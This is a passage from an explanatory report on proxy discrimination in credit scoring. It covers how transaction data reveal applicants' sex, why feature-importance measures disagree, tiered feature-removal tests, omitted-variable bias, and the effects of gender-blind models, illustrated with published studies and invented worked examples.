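| Beneficiary | 100% | £109 | £448 | £52 | £16 | £135 |

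Spending on fashion and groceries is higher in the segments with more women, partly because the Financially Secure have more money and spend the most on many things. But these categories also take up a larger share of flexible spending in the three segments with the most women. Fashion and beauty account for 6.6–7.6% there, compared with about 5% in the other two segments, and groceries account for 26–31%, compared with 20–22%. These are segment averages, so they can't show that the women in a segment did the extra spending. Grocery spending probably reflects household size as much as sex.

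Gambling does not follow the same pattern. The Financially Secure are about 80% women and spend the most on gambling, while the Credit Users, who are 70% women, spend about as little as the Beneficiaries. These figures don't fit Kim and colleagues' suggestion that the Beneficiaries gamble little because so many of them are women.

Buy now, pay later lets shoppers split a purchase into instalments. Women in the sample used it more than men, which Kim and colleagues link to its popularity with online clothes shops. Lenders have a clear reason to consider it because it is a form of borrowing. Pet insurance ranked equally with fashion spending in the model that predicts sex, but its use in lending is harder to justify. The researchers included it because optional insurance may indicate financial responsibility, but a lender would need to show that it helps predict default.

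Spending on children and school is a clearer sign of having a child, but the amounts are small. The Beneficiaries averaged £16 a month, although nearly all of them received child-related benefits. A full-time nursery place costs hundreds of pounds a month, so most of them either did not pay for one or paid in a way the categories missed, such as a transfer to a childminder. A column showing whether a customer spent anything on children or school might therefore be more informative than the amount.

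Child benefit is by far the strongest single clue to sex among the benefits. The others are weak proxies. In the same data, being female had a correlation of only 0.078 with receiving disability benefits and 0.038 with receiving carer benefits.

None of the measures of routine (persistence, burstiness and volatility) is among the eight strongest inputs to the sex predictor, though they may still carry some information, for instance through gambling. The eight strongest inputs account for 0.684 of the total importance. The remaining 0.316 is spread over more than 90 other columns, none of which can have an importance above 0.008.

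### Why importance scores disagree

The simplest way to rank features is to calculate each one's correlation with the protected attribute, which is quick and needs no model. But ordinary correlation measures only linear relationships, and it treats each feature separately. Suppose that among homeowners, men spend more than women at hardware shops, while among tenants they spend less. The overall correlation between this spending and sex could be zero, yet a model that also had data on home ownership could use the spending to predict sex.

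Tree importance accounts for combinations of features because it comes from a trained model, but it can hide a feature that nearly duplicates another. In the UK sex predictor, the "has a child" column had an importance of 0.611 and the amount of child benefit had 0.010, though both come from the same kind of payment. Once a tree has split applicants by whether they have a child, the amount adds little, so the first column gets nearly all the importance. A tester who took the ranking at face value might delete the "has a child" column and keep the amount, and the predictor would probably do about as well. The ranking also depends on the algorithm. A random forest, which considers only some of the columns at each split, would tend to divide the importance more evenly between the two.

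Shapley values, an idea from game theory, share the credit by averaging. The calculation goes through every order in which the features could join a model, records how much each feature adds when it joins, and takes the mean. Suppose a predictor has an AUC of 0.70 with the child column, the benefit amount or both, 0.56 with gambling alone, and 0.74 with gambling and either or both of the others. Three features can join in six orders:

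- In two orders, the child column joins first and adds 0.20.
- In one order, it joins after gambling but before the benefit amount and adds 0.18.
- In the other three, the benefit amount is already there and the child column adds nothing.

Its Shapley value is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.18) ÷ 6, or 0.097. The table compares each feature's Shapley value with the AUC that the predictor would lose if the tester deleted that feature.

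| Deleted feature | Shapley value | AUC lost |
|---|---|---|
| Child column | 0.097 | 0 |
| Benefit amount | 0.097 | 0 |
| Gambling | 0.047 | 0.04 |
| Child column and benefit amount together | 0.193 | 0.18 |

A tester who deleted one column at a time would conclude that only gambling mattered. Shapley values show that the child columns matter too, but they make each one seem only half as revealing as it would be alone.

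Testers usually calculate Shapley values for each applicant's score, then average their absolute values across applicants. Navya and colleagues did this for their models that predicted gender from Taiwanese credit card records. Across nine set-ups, the normalised value for the latest bill ranged from 0.026 to 0.220, and the value for the bill three months earlier ranged from 0.005 to 0.196. Some of this variation arises because the set-ups used different algorithms and columns, but successive bills are also so similar that a model can rely on one almost as easily as another. A lender that deleted the highest-ranked bill would therefore leave near copies of it in the data.

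Shapley software also needs values for the features that have not yet been added. Drawing them at random from other applicants can create impossible people, such as a parent who receives child benefit of £0. Choosing values that fit the applicant's known features can give a nonzero Shapley value to a column that the model never uses, because it is correlated with one that the model does use. Shapley values are still a good way to find candidates for deletion, but measuring the effect of a deletion requires retraining the model without the feature.

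### Removing features in tiers

The removal test deletes the clearest signs first:

1. Set aside one group of test applicants for every run, preferably from a later period than the training data. Use an algorithm that can combine features, such as XGBoost.
2. Train the attribute predictor on every feature that the credit model may use, and record its AUC.
3. Delete direct markers, such as child benefit, from the transaction records. Recalculate every total, count and timing measure, then retrain.
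4. Delete near markers, such as payments to nurseries, schools and children's shops. Recalculate and retrain.
5. Delete facts from the application form, such as age and housing status, so that only general behaviour remains. Retrain.
6. From this last set, remove one group of related features at a time, such as gambling, fashion or timing. Retrain, then restore the group before removing the next.
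7. Repeat the runs with different random training samples to see how much the AUC varies by chance.

Steps 3 and 4 delete the payments themselves because the totals would otherwise still include them. If the family status labels came from child benefit payments, those payments must be deleted before step 2.

Here are invented results for two lenders that start with the same AUC for sex.

| Features left | Lender A | Lender B |
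|---|---|---|
| All | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| No direct markers | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| No direct or near markers | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| General behaviour only | 0.86 | 0.58 |

Lender B can remove most of the signal by deleting a short list of payments, but this won't work for Lender A because its applicants' general spending reveals nearly as much as the full data. Lender A's first drop is small because other features can replace child benefit, so it doesn't show that child benefit is a weak clue.

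The same drop in AUC is also a larger relative increase in errors when the starting AUC is higher. When Lender A's AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.89, the predictor puts 11 in 100 woman-man pairs in the wrong order instead of 8, an increase of more than a third. An equal fall from 0.66 to 0.63 raises the number from 34 to 37, an increase of only 9%.

The order of deletion also affects the drops. Lender B's AUC falls by 0.08 when the tester deletes the near markers after the direct markers. If the tester had deleted the near markers first, the child benefit payments would still have supplied the same signal, and the drop might have been close to zero. So a drop measures what a tier adds to the features that remain, not how much it reveals alone.

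A high AUC on new applicants shows that the information is there, but a low final AUC may only mean that the tester used a poor algorithm or too few applicants. Changes in AUC after a deletion, including rises, are probably noise if they are no larger than the variation between runs in step 7.

Published studies rarely include this test. Navya and colleagues came close but reported only their highest AUC, so the effect of removing the personal characteristics is unknown.

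### Why deleting the top feature seldom works

Deleting the strongest feature often leaves other features that carry the same information. In the Bayes example where half the applicants are women, deleting child benefit reduces the probability that the applicant is a woman from 89% to 68%. If the account also shows school lunches, with a ratio of 1.5, and a large grocery bill, with a ratio of 1.3, the probability rises again to 80%. Training a model without child benefit makes this substitution automatically, because the other payments become more useful.

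Kim and colleagues' model predicted gambling with an AUC of 0.911, even though they must have withheld the gambling columns, since it would otherwise have scored close to 1. Part of its predictive power came from flexible spending totals that included the bets. A lender that deleted its gambling column to protect men but kept those totals would probably remove much less of the information than it expected.

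Even without near copies, many weak clues can make up for the loss of a strong one. Together, the 80 weak clues in the previous section's example gave an AUC of 0.90. Deleting one of them changes almost nothing, and deleting 40, half of the lender's features, lowers the AUC only to 0.81.

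## Testing whether the credit model relies on the hidden attribute

An attribute predictor can have a high AUC even if the credit model doesn't use the information about sex. For example, a lender might hold child benefit records that reveal sex but score applicants only on returned direct debits and days overdrawn, which follow the same pattern among its male and female applicants. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) draws the same distinction for insurance prices.

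A credit model can rely heavily on a single weak clue to the applicant's sex even when the AUC is low, because the weights on the other variables can change when a lender deletes the sex column.

### How gambling picks up the effect of sex

At an invented lender, women who don't gamble have a default risk of 10%. Gambling adds 2 points to that risk, and being a man adds 4. Men make up 60% of the gamblers and 30% of the non-gamblers. A blind model learns the average default rate of each group, as it did with the chain store's shoppers:

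- Gamblers: 0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 12% = 14.4%.
- Non-gamblers: 0.3 × 14% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.2%.

Gambling's weight is now 3.2 points instead of 2. The extra 1.2 points are the effect of sex, calculated as the 4 points for men multiplied by the difference in the share of men (0.6 − 0.3).

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Let *G* be 1 for gamblers and 0 for others, and *M* be 1 for men and 0 for women. The true risk is

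risk = *a* + *b* × *G* + *c* × *M*

and the share of men at each value of *G* is *d* + *e* × *G*. Putting the second expression in place of *M* gives the blind model:

risk = (*a* + *c* × *d*) + (*b* + *c* × *e*) × *G*

Here *b* is 2, *c* is 4, and *d* and *e* are both 0.3. With many features, *e* is the weight on gambling in a regression that predicts sex from all of them at once.

The bias equals *c* × *e*, so it is zero if either number is zero, as it was for the chain store when women and men defaulted equally often. The bias can also shrink a weight. If being a man lowered the risk by 4 points instead of raising it, the weight on gambling would fall to 0.8.

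In effect, the blind model estimates each applicant's chance of being a man as 60% or 30% and adds that share of the 4 points to the score.

| Applicant | Actual risk | Blind score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who doesn't gamble | 10% | 11.2% | +1.2 |
| Woman who gambles | 12% | 14.4% | +2.4 |
| Man who doesn't gamble | 14% | 11.2% | −2.8 |
| Man who gambles | 16% | 14.4% | −1.6 |

The woman who gambles has the largest overestimate because her habits make her look most like a man. More features would make the estimate of each applicant's sex more accurate. If sex is linked to default, a lender whose data predict sex with an AUC of 0.9 could give nearly the same scores without the sex column as with it. Lenders can correct the weight by fitting the model differently.

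Gambling would look unimportant in a model that predicts sex. If 20% of applicants gamble, about the same share as in the UK data, then a third of the men and an eighth of the women do, and gambling alone predicts sex with an AUC of only 0.60. But deleting the sex column raises the credit model's weight on gambling by 60%.

### Competing definitions of proxy discrimination

Researchers disagree on whether a case like this is proxy discrimination, and even on whether gambling is a proxy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) has the loosest definition, which counts any feature that correlates with a protected attribute. Under that definition, most features drawn from bank transactions are proxies.

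*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), by an employee of the US lender Upstart, also looks only at the link between a feature and the attribute, but requires the link to be strong for at least one value of the feature. A feature is a proxy if, among people with some value of it, the odds of belonging to a group are more than a chosen factor times the odds among all applicants. The paper uses factors of 19 and 3 as illustrations.

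*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful at least partly because it does so. One example is a life insurer that uses a model to set higher prices for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to come from families with these variants, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information. If the model already included genetic risk, membership would probably no longer help predict claims.

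The same insurer is probably not discriminating by proxy on race, even though its prices burden African Americans more, because membership would be just as predictive if race were added to the model. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) gives an example closer to lending, in which shopping at a men's clothing store predicts car insurance claims because it reveals gender.

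Prince and Schwarcz think proxy discrimination by AI is almost inevitable when the law forbids using a trait that predicts the outcome and no permitted data capture the same information more directly. It is not universal, though, and they cite a study of one car insurer whose credit-based scores were not a proxy for customers' income.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, look inside the model. For them, a model uses a proxy if some part of its calculation is both strongly associated with the attribute and influential on the decision. They measure the association as

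1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) ÷ H(X,Z)

where X is the output of that part, Z is the attribute and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The measure works in both directions so that merely using data from which someone could infer the attribute, such as a full purchase history, doesn't count as using a proxy.

Influence is the chance that the decision changes if the tester replaces the part's output for one randomly chosen person with its output for another. With a cut-off of 12%, the invented lender refuses every gambler and accepts everyone else, so gambling's influence is 0.32, the chance that two random applicants differ in whether they gamble. With a cut-off of 15%, it would accept everybody and the influence would be zero, even though the scores would not change.

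*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) gives a stricter definition that applies to single decisions. A reason for a decision is a proxy for sex if it does not mention sex but applies only to people of one sex. In the paper's credit example, a man called Yahya is classed as a good risk for reasons that apply only to men.

The table applies these definitions to gambling at the invented lender and to child benefit in the UK data that Kim and colleagues studied. The UK figures use the rounded shares of women (48%) and men (7%) with the child label.

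| Definition | Is gambling a proxy for sex? | Is child benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* | Yes | Yes |
| Sharma | No: the odds rise by a factor of 2.7 | At a factor of 3, but not at 19: the odds rise by a factor of about 7 |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Yes, for 1.2 of its 3.2 points | Unknown, because the data contain no defaults |
| Datta and colleagues | Only weakly: association 0.03, influence 0.32 | Association 0.07, influence unknown |
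| *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* | No: 40% of gamblers are women | No: 5% of recipients are men |

Even child benefit, the clearest clue to sex in the UK data, is not a proxy under some of these rules. Definitions based on one strong proxy are a poor fit for transaction data because much of the information comes from many weak clues.

Prince and Schwarcz's definition of a proxy fits best for testing a particular credit model because it takes default into account. It also leads directly to a test, because a feature that stands in for sex loses some or all of its weight when sex is added to the model. Sharma objects to definitions that involve default because the same feature can then be a proxy in one model and not in another, which is a drawback for a lender that wants a single list of banned columns.

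### A stand-in that came back

Datta and colleagues showed how a model can replace a proxy that its developer has removed. They imagined a financial firm that wants to find customers with high incomes without using their marital status. They trained a decision tree on about 48,000 US census records without the marital status column, then searched every part of the tree for proxies.

The strongest proxy was a column called "relationship", which was little more than a more detailed version of marital status. Datta and colleagues deleted it and retrained the tree. The new tree's predictions had only a low association with marital status, so testing only the output would have been reassuring. But the tree contained a rule that used three columns, none of which refers to marriage, to pick out people aged 31 or under, of one sex, with a capital loss of no more than $1,882.50. The rule had an association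 of 0.1 with marital status and an influence of 0.1, which Datta and colleagues call relatively strong.

Both the association and the influence are modest, and they come from one tree on one dataset. Even so, a lender has to repeat its tests on the retrained model after every deletion.

Using the search on bank data requires access to the model's full workings and to applicants' marital status or sex. The search examines one part of the model at a time, so it can miss many parts that each have a little influence, even if their combined influence is large. Its results also depend on how the developers wrote the model, so they can differ between two models that give every applicant the same score. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs could have all the properties they wanted.

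They also leave people to decide whether a proxy is acceptable. In a model that predicted students' grades, time spent studying was a proxy for alcohol use, but they considered study time fair to use. In a model for advertising credit cards, they thought income was a justifiable proxy for health, but a rule about the number of children in a family might not be justifiable.

### Predicting sex from the score

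The simplest test of reliance is to measure how well the credit score alone predicts sex. An outside auditor can run it without seeing the model, because it requires only the scores and the sex labels. If a model trained to predict sex from the features has an AUC of 0.92 but the credit score has an AUC of 0.52, the credit model leaves most of the information about sex unused, at least on average.

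A higher figure is harder to interpret. At the invented lender, the blind score predicts sex with an AUC of 0.60. If the lender corrected gambling's weight from 3.2 points to 2, the AUC would still be 0.60, because gamblers would still score higher than everyone else. So the test cannot distinguish a weight that reflects only gambling's own risk from one that also includes the effect of sex. Income could produce the same result at a real lender if women earned less on average.

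A low figure can also mislead. One feature may raise women's scores while another lowers them, and the two can cancel out. The model may also use a marker that few people have. Sharma demonstrated this with artificial data on 10,000 people, 20% of whom belonged to the group. For one feature, the group's share rose steadily to 81% in the highest range of values, and the AUC was 0.91. For another, the members clustered in a narrow range of values where their share was 78%, but the AUC was only 0.52.

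A credit model that heavily penalised payments to a maternity clinic could pass in the same way, because so few applicants would have made one. To catch this, a tester can sort the scores into ten or twenty bands and look at the share of women in each. If the payment affects too few people to fill a band, the tester would have to compare those applicants' scores directly with everyone else's.

### Comparing weights with and without sex

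To test for omitted-variable bias, a lender can fit the model twice on past loans, once without sex and once with it, and compare the weights. At the invented lender, gambling's weight falls 37.5%, from 3.2 to 2, when sex is added. Huang and Hooker trace the method to the US Federal Trade Commission, which used it in 2007 to check whether credit-based insurance scores stood in for race and neighbourhood income. Colorado's insurance regulator included the test in a draft rule in 2023.

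Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, ran this test on about 79,000 car loans from a European bank, 27% of them to women. Women defaulted less often than men (1.30% against 1.82%). In a logistic regression with the other features, being a woman had a weight of −0.457, which corresponds to 37% lower odds of default.

Without gender, several other weights moved. The table shows some of them, where a negative weight means a lower risk.

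| Feature | Weight with gender | Weight without gender |
|---|---|---|
| Typically female profession | −0.511 | −0.611 |
| Typically male profession | −0.271 | −0.224 |
| Low income | −0.428 | −0.469 |
| High income | −0.455 | −0.432 |
| Widowed | 1.174 | 1.021 |

The model without gender weighed a typically female profession more in an applicant's favor and a typically male one less. Being widowed counted less against an applicant, which would make sense if most of the widowed borrowers were women. The AUC for predicting default barely changed, from 0.8901 to 0.8898 on loans set aside for testing, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that the model was treating profession and widowhood differently.

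These shifts are small, so they need to be distinguished from noise. The two weights are estimated from the same loans, so they rise and fall together, and the difference between them is much more precise than either weight. The usual formula treats the weights as independent and therefore overstates the uncertainty in their difference. By that formula, the change in the weight for female professions is only about 0.4 standard errors and would look like chance.

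Huang and Hooker found that this can reverse the test's result. They examined the car insurance prices that 34 Illinois companies quoted for the same driver in 923 zip codes, and tested whether the state's measure of local risk was partly standing in for a mostly non-white population. With the usual formula, the test flagged none of the companies. With the corrected formula, the shift in the risk measure's weight was statistically significant for all 34, and for 16 it also exceeded 10% of the original weight, a threshold they chose. The insurance industry has disputed the risk measure, and Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration. A lender can avoid the formula by refitting both models on many random resamples of its loans and measuring how much the shift varies.

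Both regressions should predict recorded default, not the credit model's score. A simple blind model's score is an exact weighted sum of its features, so if the regression already includes all of them, adding sex explains nothing more and changes no weights, even at the invented lender. The Illinois test could use prices because its regression had only two other variables, presumably far fewer than the insurers used.

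Wrong labels also weaken the test. If 10% of the invented lender's sex labels were wrong at random, gambling's weight would fall only from 3.2 to about 2.5, so the tester would attribute 0.7 points of the weight to sex instead of 1.2. The test also covers only loans that the lender granted. With hundreds of features, the effect of sex may be spread so thinly that no single weight moves by 10%. In that case, adding up the shifts for each applicant to see how much of the score they account for works better.

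Using a single weight for both sexes can also hide a difference between them. Andreeva and Matuszyk fitted separate models for men and women. Being single instead of married had a weight of 1.69 for men and 0.83 for women. Having three or more children had a weight of 0.16 for men, which was not statistically significant, and 1.11 for women. The women's figures are less certain because only 220 women in the training data had defaulted. Models such as decision trees can learn such differences without a sex column, by using other features to tell men and women apart, but they have no single weight per feature to compare.

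### Comparing explanations

For such models, testers can compare how much each feature contributes to the scores of women and men. Navya and colleagues did this with Shapley values in their audit of Taiwanese credit card data. The models looked almost perfectly fair by the standard measures of outcomes, but age (*t* = −6.98) and marital status (*t* = −2.09) contributed more to the predictions for women, and education (*t* = 2.40) contributed more for men. The *t* value is the difference divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about −2 are conventionally considered statistically significant.

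The figures don't fully support Navya and colleagues' conclusion that the models assess men and women differently. Two of the three are only just significant, and with 30,000 customers even a trivial difference can produce a large *t*. Contributions also differ whenever the groups themselves do. The invented lender's blind model gives gambling the same weight for everyone, but gambling raises the average man's score by 0.43 points and lowers the average woman's by 0.24, relative to the average applicant, only because more men gamble.

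Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, reduce this problem by comparing similar people. They match each applicant with the most similar applicant of the other sex, using financial features and whether the loan was repaid. They then calculate how much each feature contributes to each person's score, measured from the same reference point. With separate reference points, such as a male average income of $50,000 and a female average of $55,000, a man's income of $60,000 and a woman's of $62,000 would make contributions in the ratio of 10 to 7 even if the model treated income identically. Finally, they measure the distance between the two sets of contributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for opposite.

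On 1,000 German loans, an ordinary neural network reached the same decision for different reasons in 68% of cases. With three methods designed to make outcomes fairer, the figure was about 90%. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that equalising outcomes can hide unequal reasoning.

The second figure probably exaggerates the problem. The three methods produced models with AUCs for default of only 0.51, 0.57 and 0.62, against 0.74 for the ordinary network, and the explanations of a model that predicts little better than chance may be mostly noise. The first figure is hard to interpret because matched applicants are never identical, so some difference in their explanations is normal. In a test on artificial data, where the outcome depended only on financial features unrelated to group membership, the ordinary network still gave the same decision for different reasons in 39% of cases. The German data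 also include a "personal status" field that encodes gender. Popoola and Sheppard left it out of the matching but apparently not out of the models, so the 68% may not apply to a blind model.

Comparing explanations also misses the problem at the invented lender. A man and a woman who both gamble get the same contribution from gambling, 3.2 points more than a non-gambler, so the distance between their explanations is zero. The woman's score is too high because the model treats them alike. The comparison is better suited to complex models, such as one that penalises gambling more heavily when someone also spends little on clothes. A tester who uses it should first match women with other women and men with other men. Only a difference between the sexes that is larger than the difference within each sex is evidence that the model treats them differently.

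## Measuring who gains and who loses when sex is left out

A credit model can use a stand-in for sex without changing any decision. The invented lender's blind model gives gambling too much weight, but it accepts everybody at a cut-off of 15%, so nobody loses a loan. A tester can find out who gains and who loses by training two models on the same past loans, one with the sex column and one without it, and comparing their decisions on the same applicants. In most published comparisons, women got fewer loans from the model without the column, because the women in those data had repaid better than the men. Where women had repaid worse, they probably got more loans from that model.

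### Measures that can disagree

In the table, two invented lenders each receive applications from the same 100 women and 100 men.

| | Women, lender A | Men, lender A | Women, lender B | Men, lender B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Approved | 50 | 50 | 64 | 50 |
| Approved and would repay | 48 | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 60% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
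| Repayment rate among those approved | 96% | 90% | 94% | 90% |

Lender A approves half of the women and half of the men, so it has no acceptance gap. But it rejects 40% of the women who would have repaid and only 25% of the men who would have, a gap of 15 percentage points against women. Lender B approves 75% of the people in each group who would have repaid, so it has no gap on this measure, but its overall approval rate is 14 percentage points higher for women than for men.

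Many American testers divide the lower acceptance rate by the higher one instead of subtracting. Lender B's ratio is 50 ÷ 64, or 0.78. US hiring guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact, so by that rule there is evidence of adverse impact on men at lender B. The ratio and the gap can rank lenders differently. A lender that approves 5% of women and 8% of men has a gap of 3 points and a ratio of 0.63, while one that approves 85% of women and 95% of men has a larger gap, 10 points, but a ratio closer to parity, 0.89.

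A lender usually has to choose between measures of fairness. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, cite a theorem that a well-calibrated model can satisfy at most one of three common measures at a time: equal acceptance, equal error rates and equal repayment among those approved.

Repayment among approved applicants is the easiest of these to misread. At both lenders the approved women repay more often than the approved men, but *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* explains why this doesn't prove that women faced a stricter test. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's risk exactly and approves everyone below 10%. If half of the approved women have a risk of 2% and half a risk of 8%, while all the approved men have a risk of 8%, then 5% of the women and 8% of the men will default, even though everyone faced the same cut-off.

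The gap in approval rates between men and women who would have repaid is hard to measure, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers therefore usually simulate acceptance and refusal among past borrowers, all of whom some lender had already approved. Statistical methods can estimate the missing outcomes, but Andreeva and Matuszyk cite an earlier test in which these methods did not help.

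### Where women repaid better than men

Andreeva and Matuszyk ran the comparison on their European car loan data, in which women had defaulted less often than men. Removing sex from the model barely affected its accuracy but changed who got the loans. The table shows the results with the cut-off set to refuse 60% of unmarried applicants.

| | Model with sex | Model without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarried women accepted | 55% | 46% |
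| Unmarried men accepted | 29% | 35% |
| Acceptance gap in women's favour | 26 points | 11 points |
| Men's rate divided by women's | 0.53 | 0.76 |

About 41% of the unmarried borrowers were women. Out of every 1,000 such applicants, the blind model would therefore accept about 37 fewer women and about 35 more men. The total number of loans would stay about the same.

The blind model more than halved the acceptance gap, but the women who lost loans under it were better risks than the men who replaced them. The model had no direct way to account for this difference, and a regulator who looked only at the acceptance gap would conclude that the blind model was fairer.

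The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. The comparison covers only unmarried people, because the paper's referees pointed out that in married couples the man usually applies. The 60% refusal rate is also artificial. The bank had granted all these loans, and more than 98% of the borrowers repaid on time by the bank's definition, so the simulated lender refuses mostly good customers.

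*Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) compares three legal regimes by building credit models under each, using public data on more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. In the first regime, lenders may collect and use gender, as in Singapore. In the second, they may collect it but not use it in individual decisions, as in the EU. In the third, they may do neither, as in the United States outside mortgage lending. According to *AI Bias*, a summary from the Smith School of Business at the lead author's university, one simulation found that using gender would cut women's rejection rates by 30 to 50% and leave men's unchanged.

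These figures are relative, so if a lender rejects 20% of women, a cut of 30 to 50% would bring that down to between 10% and 14%. If men's rejections stay the same while women's fall, the lender must be making more loans in total. In the car-loan experiment, each extra woman displaced a man, but here women and the lender gain and men lose nothing. Ovchinnikov estimates in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* that banning the use of gender reduces profit by about 0.25%.

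The article also reports the study's finding that a ban increases discrimination by nearly 2.8 times. This figure is weaker evidence than the change in rejection rates because it compares repayment among approved women and men, which can differ even if every applicant faces the same cut-off. It is given without a baseline, so it could mean an increase from half a point to 1.4 points or from 5 points to 14.

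Women can also be charged too much for a loan. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* audited a US lender that sets both approvals and interest rates automatically, without using gender. The researchers calculated the lender's yearly return on 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, separately for women and men. If the lender had priced everyone's risk correctly, the returns should have been about equal. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, so women were paying too much for their level of risk.

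The lender's policy of demanding a higher return from riskier customers does not explain that difference, because men were the riskier group. The lender aimed for higher returns from men and lost a larger share of the money it lent them. The researchers could not see the lender's own risk scores, so they trained a model on the same features, and it overestimated women's risk. Gender was inferred from first names, and errors in those labels would normally make the difference in returns look smaller than it is.

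### Where women repaid worse, and where it hardly mattered

Hurlin and colleagues used 1,000 German consumer loans in which 35% of the women and 28% of the men had defaulted. They trained six kinds of model with the gender column and six without it, then tested whether the difference between women's and men's acceptance rates was larger than chance would produce. With gender, it was for all six models. Without gender, it was only for the neural network. Since the women defaulted more often, the models with gender presumably accepted fewer of them, and deleting the column presumably helped them.

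Here too, the result depended on the measure. Among borrowers who had repaid, only one of the six models that included gender (XGBoost) treated women and men significantly differently.

A model can pass the test and still have a large gap if the sample is small. The German data contain only 310 women, so if about 75% of applicants were accepted, a gap would have to reach almost 6 percentage points to be statistically significant. The logistic regression without gender passed with a *p*-value of 0.07, which corresponds to a gap of about 5 points. Hurlin and colleagues repeated the exercise on Taiwanese credit cards, using 8,575 customers kept out of training. There the XGBoost model failed, although by the same calculation its gap was probably 2 points or less. A lender is more likely to pass if it tests fewer applicants, so it should report the gap and its margin of error, not only whether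 it passed.

Small technical choices also changed the result of the fairness test. A decision tree without gender passed easily. When Hurlin and colleagues changed the range of settings the software could choose from, such as the maximum number of levels in the tree, the new tree failed. Both trees followed normal industry practice, and a lender could have used either. The German models are less accurate than their scores indicate, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same 1,000 loans.

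The evidence on whether complex models are worse than simple ones is mixed. According to the Smith School of Business summary, machine learning models discriminated less by gender than traditional statistical ones. Hurlin and colleagues cite a study of US mortgages in which machine learning widened the gap between the interest rates of white and Asian borrowers and those of Black and Hispanic borrowers. A more accurate model separates good risks from bad ones more sharply, so its effect on a group depends largely on how that group has repaid.

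### Which sex loses, and by how much

Deleting the sex column hurts whichever sex repays better than its other data suggest. A simple formula shows how much. Take a woman and a man who are identical in every feature that the model can use, and let their true default risks be *w* and *m*. The model cannot tell them apart, so it gives both the average risk of past borrowers like them. If women make up a share *p* of those borrowers, then

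score = *p* × *w* + (1 − *p*) × *m*

The woman's score is too high by (1 − *p*) × (*m* − *w*), and the man's is too low by *p* × (*m* − *w*). The table gives these errors for a woman with a risk of 6% and a man with a risk of 10%.

| Women among similar past borrowers | Woman's risk overstated by | Man's risk understated by |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
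| 74% | 1.0 point | 3.0 points |
| 90% | 0.4 points | 3.6 points |

Leaving sex out of a credit model changes the smaller group's scores more. In INSEAD Knowledge, Ovchinnikov says about 80% of past borrowers worldwide are men, which would explain why women's rejections changed much more than men's in the Home Credit simulation. A lender like the one in the UK study, where 74% of applicants were women, would score most women about right and men too generously.

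If women are the worse risks, *m* − *w* is negative and every error changes sign, so the blind model underestimates women's risk. The sign depends on the difference between women and men with the same inputs to the blind model, not on raw default rates. Women might default more often overall only because they earn less. A model that includes income could then still rate a woman a better risk than a man on the same pay, and removing sex from it would raise her predicted risk.

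The error is largest for women whose habits look like men's, like the woman who gambles in the example of the invented lender. For a woman whose spending is typical of women, *p* is close to 1 and the error almost disappears. A lender with rich transaction data should therefore harm fewer women by leaving out sex, but the harm would be concentrated on women with unusual habits. An average over all women could easily miss this harm.

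Real models do not reach this ideal. Kelley and colleagues could predict gender from the other Home Credit features with up to 91% accuracy, so those features contained most of the information about gender. Yet the models without gender still rejected many more women than the models with it. A model trained only to predict default need not reconstruct sex exactly, particularly when sex is only a small part of what determines repayment.

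### What richer data change

Lenders often present alternative data as a way to reach people whom traditional scoring overlooks. *Fair Models in Credit* (Kim, Lessmann and colleagues, 2023), whose first author also led the UK study, is the most relevant test of this for bank transactions. It covers 129,457 loans of up to €700 that an online lender made in Spain between 2013 and 2019. The researchers trained one model on traditional data (the application form and credit bureau file), a second on the same data plus bank transactions, and a third on all of that plus details of the applicant's device. None of the models used sex, age, marital status or children as inputs.

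The table shows each group's acceptance rate minus the comparison group's, in percentage points. The second column gives the actual difference in repayment.

| Group and comparison | Repayment | Traditional data | With bank transactions | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +0.9 | +6.2 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Single people, compared with married | −2.0 | −6.5 | −5.3 | −4.9 |
| Divorced people, compared with married | −2.0 | −12.1 | −8.1 | −8.2 |
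| Lone parents, compared with everyone else | −6.2 | −3.0 | −3.7 | −3.3 |
| Three or more children, compared with none | −2.0 | −2.3 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

Bank transaction data nearly eliminated women's lead and considerably improved the prediction of default, raising the AUC from 0.658 to 0.728. Women in these data repaid only slightly more often than men, so the traditional model had favoured them by more than their record justified, and the bank data corrected that. Divorced applicants gained but remained 8 points behind married ones, although their repayment rate was only 2 points lower. The bank data made little difference for lone parents and people with several children.

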